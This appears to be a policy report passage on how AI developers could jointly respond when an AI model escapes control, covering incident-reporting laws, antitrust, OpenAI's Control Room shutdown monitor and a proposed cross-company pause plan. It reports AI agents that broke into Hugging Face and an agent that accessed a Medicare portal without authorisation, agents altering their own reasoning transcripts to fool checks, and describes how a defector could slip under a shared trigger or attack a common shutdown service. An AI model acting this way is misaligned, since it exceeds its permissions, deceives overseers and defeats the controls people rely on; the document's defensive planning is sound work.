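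*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modeled the proposed authority on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. FINRA can fine and expel its members, most US brokers have to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies' version would have no government oversight, and they have not said how it would enforce its standards.

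Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are working to set up an AI safety organization, had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The first round of evaluations would probably exclude Meta and many open-weight developers. The working group had also not decided whether the organization should test models itself.

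A common standard for incident reports could help with the delays seen in July, especially if it required every company to staff a contact point at weekends. But the plan concerns tests, audits and reports, and nothing made public so far would oblige Google to act if an OpenAI model escaped. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, but it does not bind other companies.

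### Exercises and trusted access

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which cites Axios, describes leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI system damages banks, telecommunications, power or water supplies. Each company appears to be preparing on its own. A company can learn from this which of its staff may order a shutdown, but not that a rival's emergency number goes unanswered on a Saturday, or that each company expects the other to call the government. Two developers could learn much more, with little effort, by sending each other an unannounced test report and timing the reply.

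Trusted-access programmes for defenders, such as the one Hugging Face joined after the intrusion, are further along. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also release some models to selected partners first. OpenAI wants governments and developers to go further and make it policy to give defenders access to advanced AI.

These programmes are a kind of prior authorisation within one principal hierarchy, and they don't connect developers to each other. An approved OpenAI customer cannot stop a misbehaving Claude agent and has no assurance that Anthropic will read its warning. A defector that stole an approved account would also gain access to a less restricted model.

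### Whom the law requires a developer to tell

Of these links, only reporting laws can compel a developer to disclose information. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. TensorFeed reports that it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but signatories can use it to meet a binding duty under the EU's AI Act to report serious incidents without undue delay.

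| Rule | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as signed in 2025 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
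| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |
| EU code, a death | The same | 10 days |
| EU code, other serious harm | The same | 15 days |

None of these rules requires a developer to tell its rivals. SB 53 lets California's emergency office pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The office must also accept reports from the public, so a company that noticed a rival's model misbehaving could report it, but would not have to, because the duty to report covers only a developer's own models.

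The deadlines suit oversight better than defence, because a defector could grow substantially before they expire. One that doubled its resources every two days would have 1.4 times its original resources after 24 hours, 5.7 times after five days and 181 times after 15 days.

California's reporting threshold is also high. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the intrusion in California. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the intrusion better, and explicitly includes a model that copies its own parameters to an outside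 computer.

A duty for developers to search their own records promptly when a victim asks would have been more useful than shorter deadlines, which would not have recovered the week that the two companies lost in July. Under the EU code, the deadline runs from when a developer learns that its model was involved, and OpenAI told the public the day after it learned this.

More laws may follow. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports that Australia announced rules on 10 November, prompted by an OpenAI agent that had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. The rules would create an AI safety regulator and require rapid incident reports. Despite the article's title, they are not yet law, and the government expects to legislate in early 2027.

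California is considering whether to let the state order emergency shutdowns, a power that reporting laws lack. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommends it, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January. Members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). A shutdown order could make a reluctant company stop its own system without any rival having to force it, but California could hardly enforce one against a developer in Beijing.

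Officials would also need staff who could judge a technical report at night. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an institution able to receive reports may not be able to act on them.

### Antitrust

Antitrust law could make it risky for developers to jointly cut off a rival's system, but it seems a much smaller obstacle to sharing warnings. The Frontier Model Forum says it built its exchange to comply with antitrust law, and Lehane said in September that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety. OpenAI wants the talks to continue, so his statement is less reassuring than a regulator's opinion would be.

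In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats, provided they design the exchange properly. Technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans, and much of a warning about a defecting AI system, such as the servers it uses, would be the same kind of technical information. In December 2024, however, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, so companies have less guidance on cooperation that goes beyond exchanging technical details.

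Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. Claims Journal reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September a person familiar with the matter said that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but Claims Journal rated the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim. The exemption as described would protect a company that warned its rivals, but it is unclear whether it would protect several companies that then acted together.

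Developers could avoid much of the legal risk by leaving the decision to stop a system with the company that runs it. If Anthropic sends evidence to OpenAI and OpenAI pauses its own model, there is no boycott. Each company can also decide separately to block suspicious traffic from its own network. A plan that committed members to these steps would still be an agreement between competitors, but it should be easier to defend if its criteria were neutral and applied equally to every member's models. Companies can ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, and it would be sensible to do so before an incident occurs.

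### Stopping one's own system and stopping a rival's

OpenAI has made substantial progress towards fast control of its own models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and either alert staff or pause the job themselves, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly between checks.

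If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI has therefore authorised these responses in advance.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring model decides to intervene, and in July OpenAI took 22 days to decide. Control Room also covers OpenAI's research jobs, while the company stops its public services by other means.

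Rival developers cannot give Control Room orders. If Anthropic found an OpenAI model attacking its customers, it could block the attack within its own systems and ask OpenAI to stop the model. Someone at OpenAI would then have to receive the request, believe it, and find the right job among many, which could take from minutes to days.

Cloud companies are a partial exception, because some rent computers to AI developers they compete with, as Amazon and Google do to Anthropic. A host can cut off a customer's machines, and Modal's help to Hugging Face in July shows that a host can be a useful ally. But a host may be unable to tell a defecting model's work from any other job, and switching off a competitor's servers by mistake would be very costly.

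Giving rivals direct access to the switch would create a worse problem, because a defector that broke into one developer could then halt the others. It would be safer for each developer to keep its own switch and promise the others that it will respond to a specified kind of report within a set time.

### A plan agreed before the emergency

Suppose that developers A and B make such a promise while nothing is wrong. Their plan might work as follows:

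1. They agree on a trigger that night staff can recognise. For example, a model has copied itself, or passwords it holds, to a computer that none of its principals authorised.
2. They agree on what counts as evidence. A's report about B's model must name something that B can look up in B's own records, such as an account, a server or a password.
3. They list the permitted actions. B pauses the accounts or jobs named in the report and preserves the records, and A may block them from its own systems. Neither company may enter anyone else's computers.
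4. They set time limits. B checks the report within an hour. If B pauses a customer's account, the pause ends after 12 hours unless a person at B renews it.
5. They review every use. Within a week both companies give their records to an outside reviewer, who decides whether the report was justified and who pays for any loss.

The plan would remove most of the waiting for approval. In the earlier timing illustration, the fourth of five approvals took 3.85 days on average, and the defector had grown 3.8-fold by then. If every developer finished its checks within six hours, the defector would grow by only about 9% in that time.

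The trigger should describe behaviour, because developers disagree about how dangerous their models are. The Next Web reports that in August OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. Both may have been right about their own models, but companies that differ this much would waste hours debating whether an incident was "catastrophic". They could settle much more easily whether a program had appeared on an unauthorised server. Even within one company, definitions may differ: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and EU law, acknowledges that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

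The rule on evidence lets a company check a rival's report without trusting the rival. The server name and the credentials that finally connected the two investigations in July were evidence of this kind.

Pausing only what the report names keeps the cost of a mistake low. A developer with $10 billion in annual sales would lose about $14 million if its whole service stopped for 12 hours, but would lose very little from pausing one customer. Ending a pause automatically is more debatable, since a real defector would benefit if the person who should renew the pause was asleep. For research models, which have no customers waiting, the safer default is to keep the job stopped until a person restarts it.

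### False alarms

Developers could reduce false alarms by requiring reports from more than one company, but they would then miss some real defectors. Suppose five developers each run a detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, independently of the others.

| Reports needed for a response | False responses | Real defector caught, if each developer has an 80% chance of noticing it | Real defector caught, if each has a 40% chance |
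|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 a year | 99.97% | 92% |
| 2 | 1 every 2.8 years | 99.3% | 66% |
| 3 | 1 every 280 years | 94% | 32% |

When a defector is easy for everyone to see, requiring a second report removes nearly all false alarms and lets almost no additional defectors through. When the defector is harder to see, the same requirement lets about a third of defectors through. The July intrusion was hard to see, because for a week only one company knew that it was under attack. A reasonable compromise is to let one report trigger a short pause of the named accounts and to require a second before anything harsher, such as stopping a model for all its users.

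### Forged evidence and misuse by competitors

As well as planting false evidence against an honest system, a defector might alter the records of its own behaviour. Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to cover their tracks and modify transcripts of their reasoning (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). METR found that the agents very rarely thought about hiding from people, but an agent may also alter a transcript to fool an automatic check. Manning's colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to read the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

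Developers should therefore give little weight to anything that the accused system, or the system accusing it, could have written. Records from a machine that neither system can reach are better evidence. A cryptographic signature helps B confirm that a report came from A and that nobody changed it on the way. The report may still be false, because A's systems may already have contained planted files when A's staff signed it.

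A competitor could also abuse the plan without forging anything. It might report a harmless oddity on the day of a rival's product launch, or use a report to request records that reveal the rival's customers and methods. The Frontier Model Forum already limits the use of shared information to safety purposes, and an emergency plan could include the same rule. The plan could also withdraw the right to a fast response from companies that repeatedly send careless reports. But penalties for honest mistakes would discourage reporting, so the reviewer should penalize only reports that the sender knew, or could easily have found out, were wrong.

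李 reports a different concern among smaller companies, that the planned standards authority could become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-weight developers. If the three largest companies also controlled an emergency plan, they might approve a pause for a start-up more readily than one for themselves. An outside reviewer they did not appoint would help prevent this. Even so, the plan would do little about open-weight models unless cloud companies also joined.

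### When a shared trigger fails for everyone

Developers that adopt the same trigger share its gaps. A defector that learned the definition above could avoid copying itself or its passwords and instead persuade people to run a similar program. It might then stay below every member's threshold.

A common fault can cause the opposite error, a false response. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because so many organisations depended on the same product. If one bad update a year set off all five detectors in the illustration at once, a rule requiring three reports would produce a false response every year, instead of the one in 280 years shown in the table.

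Refusing all requests when Control Room fails is a good rule for research jobs, which can wait. But if several developers used one shared service to apply that rule to the AI systems that defend hospitals or banks, a defector could disable all the defenders by attacking that service. A defensive system should be able to keep protecting its own principals' machines when it loses contact with the others. Developers can share an address for reports and promise to answer them quickly, while each keeps its own detectors and remains free to stop its own models even if the common trigger has not gone off.
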